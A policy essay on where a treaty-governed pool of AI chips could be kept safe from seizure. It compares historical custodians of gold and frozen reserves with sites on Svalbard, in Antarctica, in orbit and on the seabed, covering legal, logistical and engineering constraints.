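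The chests travelled across the Sahara to Algeria, then to Marseille and on to Berlin. The last arrived only in May 1942, and the National Bank of Belgium thinks the French were deliberately slow. The Nazi leader Hermann Göring confiscated the gold, and the Prussian mint melted it into bars falsely dated 1936 and 1937. Germany used most of it to obtain hard currency, partly through Swiss banks, and bought raw materials and parts for its weapons industry.

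Belgium had an advantage over Czechoslovakia because its custodian, the Banque de France, owned property in New York. In February 1941 the former Belgian prime minister Georges Theunis sued the bank there. A newspaper report of the time, *BEING HANDED TO GERMANY*, said that the Belgians had obtained a writ against £70 million of the bank's funds. The court suspended its decision because the French could not call witnesses during the war, but France eventually repaid Belgium in full. France then recovered about 130 tonnes from the gold that the Allies had found in Germany or collected from neutral countries.

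In 1946 the United States, Britain and France set up a commission to share out that gold in proportion to each country's losses, without trying to work out whose bars were whose. Czechoslovakia did not get its claim recognised until 1952. Michálek shows that the United States, which had promised to return the gold, then used its influence to block the return for another 30 years. The gold reached Prague in 1982, 43 years after Czechoslovakia lost it.

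### Euroclear and Russia's reserves

Euroclear, a company in Brussels, records who owns bonds and shares and collects payments for the owners. Russia's central bank kept much of its foreign reserves there. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned transactions with the central bank. Euroclear kept collecting the money as the central bank's bonds matured but could not pay it out. It now holds about €200 billion of Russian funds, more than 80% of its balance sheet, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). That is nearly a third of Belgium's annual economic output.

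Since 2024 the EU has taken most of the profit Euroclear earns by investing the frozen Russian cash and used it to support Ukraine, including by helping to repay $50 billion in loans from the G7 countries. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a much larger "reparations loan". Euroclear would lend the Russian cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid for the damage it had done. Russia would keep its legal claim on Euroclear, so the Commission argued that the loan was not confiscation.

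The Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, objected that his country would bear most of the risk. If a peace deal or a court required Euroclear to pay Russia before Ukraine had repaid the loan, Euroclear would not have the money and Belgium might have to pay. De Wever wanted the other EU governments to share the full cost and provide cash at short notice, and he wanted other countries holding Russian reserves to take part. Several governments were unwilling to sign such an open-ended guarantee. Russia called the plan theft, and De Wever said Moscow had warned that Belgium would feel the consequences "for eternity".

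On 12 December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite. Previously all its members had to agree to renew it every six months, so one government could have released the money by refusing. The same day, the Russian central bank announced a lawsuit against Euroclear in Moscow. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on the reparations loan and decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets. They reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay that debt.

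The dispute has since moved mostly to the courts. The Moscow court ruled against Euroclear on 15 May 2026, according to BRF's *Euroclear verklagt russische Zentralbank vor Brüsseler Unternehmensgericht*. The court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear is suing in Belgium to block the judgment, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). In September, the Russian central bank challenged an EU regulation that prevents it from recovering its money, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

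In November the Russian central bank asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to seize documents from Euroclear. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports that the bank's lawyers claimed EU officials had changed a regulation over the summer to suit the company. News Made Clear's *Russian central bank seeks seizure of Euroclear documents* (2026) reports that the EU was again considering whether to use the bank's assets at Euroclear for Ukraine. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that no amount of capital would let the company withstand a unilateral confiscation. The Belgian state is one of Euroclear's shareholders, so Belgian taxpayers could end up paying.

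Belgium's refusal is encouraging, because a small country resisted most of its closest allies over a cause it supported. But the pressure was mild compared with what France faced in 1940. Nobody threatened to invade Belgium or cut off its trade to get the money, and the EU could borrow €90 billion elsewhere. If a treaty put most of the world's chips under monitoring, a government that wanted a million of them would have nowhere else to get them.

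Chinese leaders would probably pay more attention to the freeze than to Belgium's refusal. The EU locked a nuclear power out of its own reserves within four days of the start of a war, which strengthens the worry that a European host would cut China off from its chips in a war over Taiwan. China might still accept that risk if the same event also shut down the American chips in the pool.

### Returning the asset and preventing its use

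Belgium's fear of liability helped protect the Russian reserves. A chip treaty could use the same incentive by making the host pay for any chips it gave up. France was also liable for the Belgian gold, but it handed the gold over because the German army was a more immediate threat than a lawsuit. Liability seems useful against political pressure from allies but not against an occupying power. A small host also probably couldn't pay enough to compensate a country that had lost a race to superintelligence.

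Returning gold can fully compensate its owner. Gold bars are interchangeable, and a clerk can restore ownership by changing a ledger entry. Gold also held its value during the 43 years Czechoslovakia waited for its return. Its dollar price was about ten times as high in 1982 as in 1939, while American consumer prices had risen about sevenfold. A chip, however, would be nearly worthless for frontier work after a little over four years.

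Even for gold, restitution did not undo what the thief had gained. By the time France repaid Belgium, Germany had already turned the Belgian gold into war supplies. With chips, this kind of gain would account for almost the whole loss, because the thief could return every chip undamaged and keep the trained model, which is easy to copy and hide. A million H100s could repeat the largest known training run in about six days, while the Reichsbank took about ten days to dispose of the Czechoslovak gold.

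A custodian can give away the use of an asset without giving up the asset. Euroclear still owes Russia the full principal of its reserves, while Ukraine benefits from the earnings. A chip host that secretly sold computing time to a patron would be doing much the same, and granting a login would be as easy as moving gold from account No. 2 to account No. 17.

Splitting holdings among several custodians also protects gold better than chips. Belgium kept two thirds of its reserves out of German hands by sending them to Britain and North America. If a thief got a third of a million-chip pool, the same training run would take about 17 days instead of six. Other governments would have more time to respond, but the thief could still finish the run, so the split would not save two thirds of what the treaty was meant to protect.

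But delay would hurt a thief of chips more than a thief of gold. The Belgian gold was worth as much to Germany in May 1942 as it had been at Wiesbaden 19 months earlier. Chips left switched off for 19 months would lose about 40% of their useful life for frontier training. A host that could not refuse an order to hand over the chips might still help a lot by shutting them down, then shipping them as slowly as the French shipped the gold.

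## Antarctica and Svalbard: sites governed by treaty

The custodians of gold and reserves all answered to governments that somebody could threaten. Antarctica has no government, and Norway governs the Arctic islands of Svalbard under a treaty that gives dozens of other countries equal economic rights there. Scientists already store seeds in Svalbard and ice in Antarctica. Running a large pool of AI chips in either place would be much harder, because it would need about 100 times as much electricity as Svalbard's main town can generate, and the treaties covering the two places forbid most of the military defences that might protect it.

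### The Antarctic Treaty

Twelve governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) during the Cold War, and China joined in 1983. The treaty covers the area south of 60 degrees south latitude. Article I allows only peaceful activities and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although military personnel may help with research and other peaceful work.

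Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, no country has to give up its claim or recognise another's, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. The United States and Russia have made no claims but keep what the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) calls a "basis of claim". The French-Italian station Concordia stands on ice that Australia claims. A chip site in Antarctica would thus have no host country in the usual sense, and no local police force that could seize or defend it.

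Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but not reactors. The US Navy ran a small reactor at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972, then shipped it home along with thousands of tonnes of contaminated rock. A large data centre could therefore legally use nuclear power if its operator removed the waste from the continent.

The Antarctic Treaty's inspection rules are the most worth copying. Under Article VII, each country with a vote may send its own citizens to inspect any station or equipment at any time, without an invitation. Article VIII leaves these inspectors under their own country's jurisdiction, so no other country can lawfully arrest them for doing their job. On paper, this is much better than what the IAEA had at Zaporizhzhia. But most inspectors come in summer, and Article VII doesn't entitle them to see what a computer is running.

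New measures under the Antarctic Treaty need the approval of all of the roughly 30 voting countries. In 2022, China alone blocked special protection for the emperor penguin. Two governments can still build a station together without the others' approval, as France and Italy did. They would need unanimous approval only for rules that bind other countries, such as an exclusion zone around the chips.

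### The environmental test

The main obstacle to building would be the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), or Madrid Protocol. It makes Antarctica a natural reserve "devoted to peace and science", bans mining, and requires governments to assess each activity's environmental impact before it starts. An activity may proceed at once if its impact will be less than "minor or transitory". Otherwise the government must write an initial evaluation, or a comprehensive one if it expects the impact to be more than minor or transitory.

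A gigawatt data centre in Antarctica would clearly need a comprehensive environmental evaluation, because its waste heat could melt more than two tonnes of ice every second, even ice that starts at −52°C. The government proposing the project would have to circulate a draft evaluation, allow 90 days for comments and give the next Antarctic Treaty meeting a chance to discuss it. Waiting for that meeting cannot delay the decision by more than 15 months, and the proposing government makes the decision itself.

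Article 3 of the protocol requires governments to avoid significant harm to the air and the ice, but compulsory arbitration covers the assessment procedure, not these general principles. A determined great power could probably build its own Antarctic data centre after completing the assessment, and other governments would have no veto.

### The Svalbard Treaty

*The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) gives Norway "full and absolute sovereignty" over the islands, subject to several conditions. More than 40 countries are parties, including the United States, China and Russia.

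| Article | Rule | What it would mean for a chip site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway is sovereign | Norwegian police and courts would control the site |
| 3 | Citizens and companies of all parties may do business on equal terms, under local law | Norway could not admit American chips and refuse Chinese ones because of their nationality |
| 7 | Norway may expropriate property for public benefit if it pays proper compensation | Norway could have a legal way to take the chips |
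| 8 | Taxes must be spent on Svalbard and may not exceed what it needs | Norway could not use them to earn a large income from the site |
| 9 | No naval bases, fortifications or use for warlike purposes | Norway could not fortify the site |

Equal treatment under the Svalbard Treaty is attractive for a pool with American and Chinese owners, but it would also apply to companies from countries outside the chip treaty, which could ask to build their own data centres next door. Norway could refuse them only on grounds that applied to everyone, such as a limit on electricity use.

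The Svalbard Treaty has no inspectors and no general procedure for settling disputes, so Norway largely interprets its own obligations. Totland (2026), in *Moskvas platespiller*, reviews 75 years of Russian accusations that Norway has broken the treaty and finds no case in which it did. Totland is Norwegian but has often criticised his government's Svalbard policy, which gives his judgment some weight, though Russian lawyers would disagree.

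Norway's sovereignty over Svalbard has practical force. In August 2026 a Norwegian court ordered the arrest of the *Professor Molchanov*, a Russian research ship that also carried passengers between Murmansk and Barentsburg, the main Russian settlement on Svalbard. The Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz, which Russia owed $4.22 billion under an arbitration award, had requested the arrest, according to The Insider's *Norway seizes Russian research vessel at request of Ukraine’s Naftogaz* (2026). Naftogaz's lawyers told the Russian service of The Moscow Times that the coast guard took the ship after a 24-hour stand-off. A court upheld the arrest in October and ordered the Russian state mining company Arktikugol to pay the Ukrainian side's legal costs, according to Zagore's *Professor Molchanov to remain under arrest* (2026).

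The award concerned property in Crimea, not Svalbard. A country that put chips on the islands could therefore lose the chips to its creditors in a Norwegian court, unless the chip treaty protected them. That protection should be narrower than the immunity that helped Germany take the Czechoslovak gold. It could block creditors' claims while letting Norway refuse an order an owner gave under duress.

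### The Seed Vault

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened in 2008 inside a mountain near Longyearbyen. It stores backup seeds for genebanks, which are institutions that preserve crop varieties. Norway owns the building, but each genebank still owns the seeds it deposits. Only that genebank can withdraw them, and the vault's staff do not open the seed boxes.

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) was the first depositor to need its seeds back from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. *Safeguarding a global seed heritage from Syria to Svalbard* (Westengen, Lusty and colleagues) recounts how war forced the last staff to leave ICARDA's genebank near Aleppo, Syria, in 2014. By then, ICARDA had sent 116,476 seed samples to Svalbard. In September 2015 it withdrew about 38,000 of them in 128 crates, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard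 Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank* (2015).

ICARDA withdrew the rest in 2017 and 2019. It grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco and had returned fresh copies of 42,729 samples to the vault by August 2019, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* reports that the Aleppo genebank permanently lost only 1,657 of its 141,052 samples to the war.

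Norway returned all the seeds when their owner asked, but this was an easy test because Norway had no use for them and no patron was demanding them. The seeds were also backup copies, and chips cannot be backed up. The vault's ownership rule would not protect an owner who gives instructions under duress, as Czechoslovakia's central bank did.

In October 2016, during unusually warm and rainy weather, water ran into the entrance tunnel of the Svalbard seed vault and froze. It did not reach the seeds. The designers had expected the permafrost to keep the tunnel sealed, and after the leak became widely known in 2017, Norway paid for a new waterproof tunnel. Engineers also moved heat-producing equipment out of the mountain. A data centre would give off far more heat than that equipment, so it could not rely on frozen ground to hold it up or keep it dry.

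### Ice Memory

Concordia also has a vault, a cave that the Ice Memory Foundation (2026) opened on 14 January 2026 to preserve ice from melting mountain glaciers. Scientists can study the air and dust in this ice to reconstruct past climates. The cave is 35 metres long and stays near −52°C without refrigeration. Its builders used no construction materials, and the project needed only an initial environmental evaluation.

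By July the cave held two ice cores, one from Mont Blanc and one from the Grand Combin in Switzerland. The foundation plans to add cores from Tajikistan, Bolivia, Svalbard and possibly Russia, according to National Geographic's *This frozen Antarctic vault will hold the remains of Earth’s vanishing glaciers* (2026).

The foundation has not yet decided how to govern the ice archive. It expects to establish an international framework over the coming decade, with access based only on scientific criteria. Storing the ice before settling its governance is reasonable because the ice should last for centuries. A chip pool would need to settle who may use it before the first delivery, because a government that misused the chips could do most of the damage in the first week.

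### Electricity

Both vaults work because they store things that need almost no power. The supplies and links below are approximate.

| Site | Electricity supply | Data link | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longyearbyen | 10 MW | Two undersea cables | Flights all year, ships for most of it |
| McMurdo, Antarctica's largest station | 2 MW | Satellite | Main supply ships in January and February |
| Concordia | 0.1 MW | Satellite | Aircraft and tractors in summer |

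A million-chip pool would need about 1,000 MW. Longyearbyen's entire electricity supply could run only about 10,000 H100-equivalents. These would still be dangerous under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, since they could exceed its limit for a training run in 28 hours. But they would need about 19 months to repeat the largest known run, which is long enough for other governments to notice and respond.

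Expanding the electricity supply would be difficult. Longyearbyen replaced its coal power plant with diesel generators in 2023, and Norway has since closed its last coal mine on Svalbard. Generating a gigawatt from diesel would take about two million tonnes of fuel a year, or roughly seven supertanker loads. A large reactor would need far fewer fuel deliveries but would probably take many years to build. Mainland Norway has ample hydropower, but a site there would have an ordinary host government and would not be covered by the Svalbard Treaty.

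### Cables, ships and spare parts

Two fibre-optic cables, each more than 1,300 kilometres long, connect Longyearbyen to mainland Norway. In January 2022 something damaged one of them where the seabed drops steeply towards the deep ocean. The other kept working, so Svalbard stayed online. Norwegian police thought people had probably caused the damage but closed the case for lack of evidence. Norwegian journalists found that a Russian trawler had crossed the cable many times around the time of the damage, which is suspicious but does not prove sabotage.

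Losing both cables would mainly hurt legitimate users and the inspectors, whose monitoring data might have to go by satellite. A thief could still train a model on site, because the data might already be there. A government planning to seize the chips would therefore have a good reason to cut the cables first, and could plausibly blame a fishing boat.

No fibre-optic cable reaches Antarctica, and transport there is far slower. The two ice cores, which together weighed 1.7 tonnes, took more than 50 days to travel from Italy by ship and then needed a special flight to Concordia. A million-chip pool would weigh 16,000 tonnes, equal to more than 9,000 such shipments. Tractors can haul heavier loads overland, but no aircraft can reach Concordia once winter begins in February, according to the European Space Agency's *Passing the torch in Antarctica*.

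The site would therefore have to store about nine months of spare parts. Meta's experience suggests an upper limit of 9% a year for chip failures. At that rate, a million-chip pool could lose almost 70,000 chips before the next plane arrived. Most of the rest would keep working, so the winter would be expensive for an honest operator but would do little to stop a thief from using the chips.

### Satellite stations and warlike use

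Longyearbyen already has one large installation that handles other countries' data, the SvalSat ground station. Satellites in polar orbit pass near Svalbard on every circuit, so SvalSat can collect data from each about 14 times a day. Russia's ambassador to Norway, Nikolay Korchunov, complained in July 2026 that armed forces use data from SvalSat and from weather stations. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti quotes him as arguing that this at least blurs the limits in Article 9 of the Svalbard Treaty.

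Norway replies that Article 9 bans bases, fortifications and warlike use, but not everything with some military value. It bars the ground stations from handling data specifically for military purposes. But fishing fleets and bomber crews can use the same weather forecast, and the stations cannot control how customers later use the data. China has mainly complained about access for research. It has had a research station at Ny-Ålesund on Svalbard since 2004 and has objected to Norwegian limits on what foreign institutes may study there.

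AI chips would probably be legal under both treaties, because the bans depend on how people use equipment and chips are not weapons in themselves. Training a model to select targets would be hard to defend as peaceful. A general model is the difficult case, because the same model could help design medicines and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Civilian customers would not stop an enemy from treating the site as military, as with the Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

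Such accusations would be easier to test than those about SvalSat if inspectors could read the records of what the chips had run. Russia might still object, particularly if the chip treaty gave Russian inspectors no access. It would have some basis for calling a pool military if the United States and China had both described the chips as decisive for their security.

### Does isolation protect a site?

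The argument for a remote site is that attackers have to travel a long way by sea or air, where others can see them. There are also few local people to bribe or recruit, and other governments could destroy the chips without endangering a city. Svalbard also has a military guarantee. A NATO official confirmed that the alliance's collective defence covers the islands (Percival, 2026, *Putin Orders Development of Russian Settlements on NATO Territory*).

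But distance also slows the defenders, so whoever is already there has an advantage. On Svalbard that includes Russians, whose settlement of Barentsburg is only about 40 kilometres from Longyearbyen. The combined population of Barentsburg and the smaller Russian settlement, Pyramiden, rose from 297 in January 2025 to 419 in July 2026. In November President Vladimir Putin approved an Arctic strategy that calls for developing both settlements and no longer mentions cooperation with Norway there.

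These are mostly civilians, and the strategy has no explicit plans for military construction. Dwayne Ryan Menezes, who runs a polar policy institute, told Percival that it was "not the prelude to a military seizure" but part of a slow effort to wear down Norwegian authority. That seems right for Svalbard today, but a million chips would give Russia a much stronger reason to take a risk. Norwegian coast guard ships patrol the islands and a navy frigate visits each year, though Article 9 bars Norway from building a fort or naval base there.

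The ban on warlike use of Svalbard did not restrain either side in the Second World War. In 1941 Allied forces evacuated the Norwegian and Soviet miners and burned the coal so that Germany could not use it. German weather teams then set up secret stations, and in September 1943 two German battleships shelled Longyearbyen and Barentsburg. The islands were isolated enough for small groups to operate there for a long time. One German weather team surrendered to a Norwegian ship's captain only in September 1945, four months after the war in Europe had ended.

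Antarctica's record is better. Argentina and Britain have overlapping claims there and fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but they did not fight south of 60 degrees. The treaty probably helped, but no country has ever kept anything in Antarctica that could decide a war.

Winter would make an Antarctic site especially risky. If one country's staff took over a powered site at Concordia in February, no team could fly in to stop them until about November. A million H100s could repeat the largest known training run about 45 times by then. Other governments could still fire missiles at the site, but they would have to be confident about what was happening inside, and the staff would control the satellite link.

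### Chips in storage

Isolation would make more sense for chips that nobody was using. Switched-off chips need little electricity and no fast data link. A thief would have to move them to a data centre elsewhere before training anything, which would give other governments time to react. The move might take only a few weeks from Svalbard, since one medium-sized cargo ship could carry all 16,000 tonnes, but it would take much longer from Concordia.

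Storage like this could help answer Forethought's objection to the unequal reserves that countries would keep at home under Plan A. If both countries moved their reserves to a remote vault that both could monitor, neither could count on getting them back immediately after a breakdown. The vault would be useful for only a few years, though, because the chips would go out of date.

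## Data centres in orbit and on the seabed

A data centre in orbit, or on the seabed far from shore, would be even more isolated than one in Antarctica. Ground troops could not reach it, and its chips would be well protected against physical theft. But a government could take over a satellite by giving orders to the company that operates it, and most underwater sites depend on a nearby coast for power. Several companies are building or planning data centres in orbit or underwater for commercial reasons, although the computing power there is still tiny in late 2026.

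### What exists in orbit

In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, and used it to run a language model and train a very small one. The company has since raised another $250 million (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). A prototype should go into orbit around the Moon in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*). Starcloud may struggle to book launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket that year (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*).

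Google's Project Suncatcher would fly 81 satellites in a cluster one kilometre in radius and connect them by laser so they could work as one machine. Google plans to test two prototypes in 2027, each reportedly carrying four of its TPU chips. In November 2026 it booked a heavy-lift launch for the project from Blue Origin, according to Jewett (2026) in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*.

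In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Together they perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, the same as two or three H100s. The planned 2,800 satellites would match about 500 H100s.

In January 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites with AI chips, a project it calls Starmind. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved the plan on 25 November. The licence covers altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026) and requires SpaceX to deploy all million satellites by 2040 (Inquisitr, *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites*, 2026).

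The first model, AI1, would have a wingspan of 70 metres and supply its chips with 120 kilowatts on average, according to SpaceX's *Starmind*. A million of them would draw 120 gigawatts, at least four times as much as the world's stock of AI chips in March 2026. None has flown yet. SpaceX plans its first launches in 2027 and expects to start deploying thousands of satellites late that year at the earliest.

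Amazon, which is building a rival to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, told the FCC that SpaceX's planned constellation of a million data centre satellites would take "centuries" to build, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). SpaceX has also warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be profitable, according to Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026). Doubts about the full million seem reasonable, but a treaty pool would need far fewer satellites. At 120 kilowatts each, about 8,300 would supply 1 gigawatt, enough to run recent Nvidia chips with the combined computing power of a million H100s. SpaceX already operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, though these are much less powerful.

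### What exists under water

Microsoft ran the best-documented underwater experiment, Project Natick. It held a trial of about three months off California in 2015. In June 2018 it lowered a 12-metre steel cylinder containing 864 servers to a depth of 35 metres off Orkney, in Scotland. A cable from the shore supplied up to 240 kilowatts, and pumps moved seawater through heat exchangers behind the racks. Microsoft filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen, because oxygen and moisture corrode electronics, and left it unattended for 25 months.

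When engineers raised the cylinder in July 2020, 6 of the 855 servers they had tracked had failed (0.7%), compared with 8 of 135 (5.9%) in a matching group on land. The failure rate underwater was about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into equipment. The difference is too large to be luck, but the exact ratio is uncertain because only 14 servers failed in all. Microsoft did not turn Natick into a business, and said in 2024 that it was not building underwater data centres anywhere.

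The Chinese company Highlander has run a commercial data centre on the seabed off the island of Hainan since 2023, and in 2025 added a module with more than 400 servers. In October 2025 it finished building a second site off Shanghai. That site gets most of its electricity from offshore wind. Its first phase has a capacity of 2.3 megawatts, and Highlander plans to expand it to 24.

| Project | Status | Power | Chips |
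|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's first satellite | In orbit since 2025 | Under 1 kW for the chip | One H100 |
| Three-Body, first 12 satellites | In orbit since 2025 | No published figure | Equal to two or three H100s |
| Suncatcher prototypes | Launch due in 2027 | No published figure | Reportedly four TPUs each |
| SpaceX AI1 | First launch due in 2027 | 120 kW each | 72 Nvidia Rubin chips each |
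| Project Natick | 2018 to 2020 | 240 kW | 864 ordinary servers |
| Hainan | In service since 2023 | No reliable figure | More than 400 servers in the 2025 module |
| Shanghai | Built in 2025 | 2.3 MW, later 24 MW | Up to about 800 AI servers at first |

A pool that needed 1 gigawatt would fill about 40 sites the size of the finished Shanghai project, or more than 4,000 Natick cylinders. Seawater cooling works at small scale, but nobody has yet run a large cluster of AI chips under water for years without repairs.

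### The radiator calculation

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. There is no air or water in space to carry it away, so a satellite has to radiate it. The power radiated by each square metre of a surface is εσT⁴. Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. For a radiator at 330 K, or 57 °C, with an emissivity of 0.9:

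0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ ≈ 605 watts per square metre

A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of panel sheds about 1,210 watts. Shedding 1 gigawatt therefore takes about 0.83 square kilometres of panel, a square roughly 910 metres on a side.

Sunlight increases the radiator area needed. It delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre in orbit, and a white panel facing the Sun might absorb a fifth of that, which would raise the total area to almost 1.1 square kilometres. Operators can avoid most of this increase by keeping the panels edge-on to the Sun. Temperature matters more, because the heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Without sunlight, the radiator would need only 0.65 square kilometres at 350 K, compared with 1.2 at 300 K.

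Forrester's *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* argues that heat, not launch capacity, will limit orbital data centres. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replies that a company with 10,000 satellites in orbit knows how to get rid of heat, according to Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026). That is weak evidence, since a Starlink satellite produces only a small fraction of the heat of an AI1.

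The arithmetic supports Musk better than his own argument does. The radiator area comes to about 100 square metres per satellite when divided among 8,300 satellites. AI1 would have up to 110 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. If both faces radiate, those radiators would shed 133 kilowatts at 330 K, and would have to warm to about 340 K to shed the satellite's peak load of 150 kilowatts. The solar panels would be larger than the radiators. Generating 1 gigawatt takes 3.3 square kilometres of panels at 300 watts per square metre, a typical output for good cells in orbit.

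### Launch mass and cost

SpaceX gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton. A gigawatt of capacity would therefore weigh about 14,000 tonnes, or 18,000 if the figure refers to peak power. Both weights are close to that of a million H100s in their servers on the ground, which is 16,000 tonnes without solar panels or radiators. Newer chips account for part of the weight reduction, but the target is still ambitious.

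A Falcon 9 launch costs a customer about $74 million and lifts roughly 17.5 tonnes to low orbit, which works out to about $4,200 per kilogram. At that price, launching the pool would cost $60 billion to $75 billion, around twice the $32 billion for the equipment and buildings of a similar site on the ground. It would also take 800 to 1,000 launches, or five to six years at SpaceX's 2025 launch rate.

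The economics therefore depend on Starship, SpaceX's much larger reusable rocket. It first reached orbit in September 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). In November, SpaceX caught the ship as it returned from an orbital flight (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). The space company Voyager disclosed in 2025 that it expected to pay $90 million for a Starship launch in 2029. With 100 tonnes on board, that would be $900 per kilogram, or $13 billion to $16 billion to launch the pool. Google's researchers think prices must fall to about $200 per kilogram before launching a data centre costs about as much as powering one on the ground.

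Kennedy (2026), in *Is Starmind Realistic?*, a sceptical post on a Tesla fan blog, cites a SpaceX estimate of 30 to 50 satellites per Starship. Launching the treaty pool would then take 170 to 280 flights, and Starship had flown 15 times by November. If SpaceX reaches one launch a week, it could put the pool in orbit within about three to five years, but the first satellites' chips would be nearly obsolete for frontier training by the time the last satellites arrived.

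### Refitting existing chips

A treaty would have to deal with the chips that already exist, and data centre racks can't be sent into orbit without being redesigned. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the two companies redesigned Nvidia's newest system for orbit. The new version, Kyber Galaxy, packs 72 Rubin chips into a box a third of the normal size. According to *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026), it weighs about half a ton, tolerates radiation and recovers from errors caused by cosmic rays. Its materials also release very little gas in a vacuum.

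Proponents can reply that the chips themselves are tougher than expected. Starcloud's H100 worked in orbit. Google put a TPU in a proton beam, and the memory, its most sensitive part, showed irregularities only after almost three times the dose expected over five years. SpaceX says AI1 will accept computing modules from any supplier, so it could in principle carry Chinese chips. This suggests engineers could reuse the chips but would have to replace most of the machine around them. Doing that for a million chips would take a large factory, and the chips would be easy to steal while they were there.

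Refitting for the seabed would be easier, because Natick used ordinary servers in a sealed hull. But AI chips give off much more heat. Two of Nvidia's GB300 racks, at about 140 kilowatts each, would have needed more power than Natick supplied to all 864 of its servers.

Repair is impractical both in orbit and on the seabed. If chips failed at 9% a year, the upper limit that Meta's experience suggests, about 30% would fail over their useful life of 3.9 years. Natick's results suggest that a sealed, nitrogen-filled hull could lower the failure rate, but radiation could raise it in orbit.

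### Jurisdiction in space and at sea

Forrester asks who would control data processed outside national jurisdictions. For satellites, the law is fairly clear. Under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers an object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space, so SpaceX's satellites are under American jurisdiction. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise it.

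A small country could still become the legal host. The 1975 Registration Convention lets any "launching state" register a satellite, including a state that pays for the launch. If two states qualify, they decide between them which one registers it. The small country could therefore buy launches from SpaceX and register the satellites, if the United States agreed. But the rockets would leave from American soil, where the US government could stop them.

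On the seabed, jurisdiction depends on distance from the coast. The rules come from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not joined but mostly follows.

| Zone | Distance from the coast | Who has jurisdiction over a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | The coastal state, much as on land |
| Exclusive economic zone | 12 to 200 nautical miles | The coastal state, which alone may authorise and regulate it |
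| High seas | Beyond 200 nautical miles | No coastal state; for a ship, the state whose flag it flies |

Natick and both Chinese sites were built close to shore, so each has an ordinary host government. Farther out, in the exclusive economic zone, a host government would keep its authority over the installation, but foreign warships could sail past outside a safety zone of at most 500 metres. The government would still have a host's duties, but fewer means of keeping others away than near shore.

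A data centre on the high seas would have no host state. States may build installations there, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides few rules for a data centre on the deep seabed, and the International Seabed Authority mainly regulates mining. The site would need its own power plant or a power cable hundreds of kilometres long, and whoever controlled the other end of the cable could cut off the power.

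### Physical possession and the command link

Stealing satellites is possible but extremely hard. Astronauts on the American space shuttle brought two stranded communications satellites back to Earth in 1984, but a thief would have to do this thousands of times. The thief would then have used chips on the ground and still need a data centre to run them.

However, anyone who can send the satellites valid commands can control them without physical access. Starmind will rely almost entirely on laser links, with radio as a backup that can carry commands, according to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The lasers connect to Starlink, which passes the traffic to ground stations. People with access to SpaceX's control systems could therefore start a training run remotely, and the American government could order them to. Seizing the pool this way would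 be easier than seizing a data centre in Abu Dhabi, where American troops or officials would first have to deal with a foreign government.

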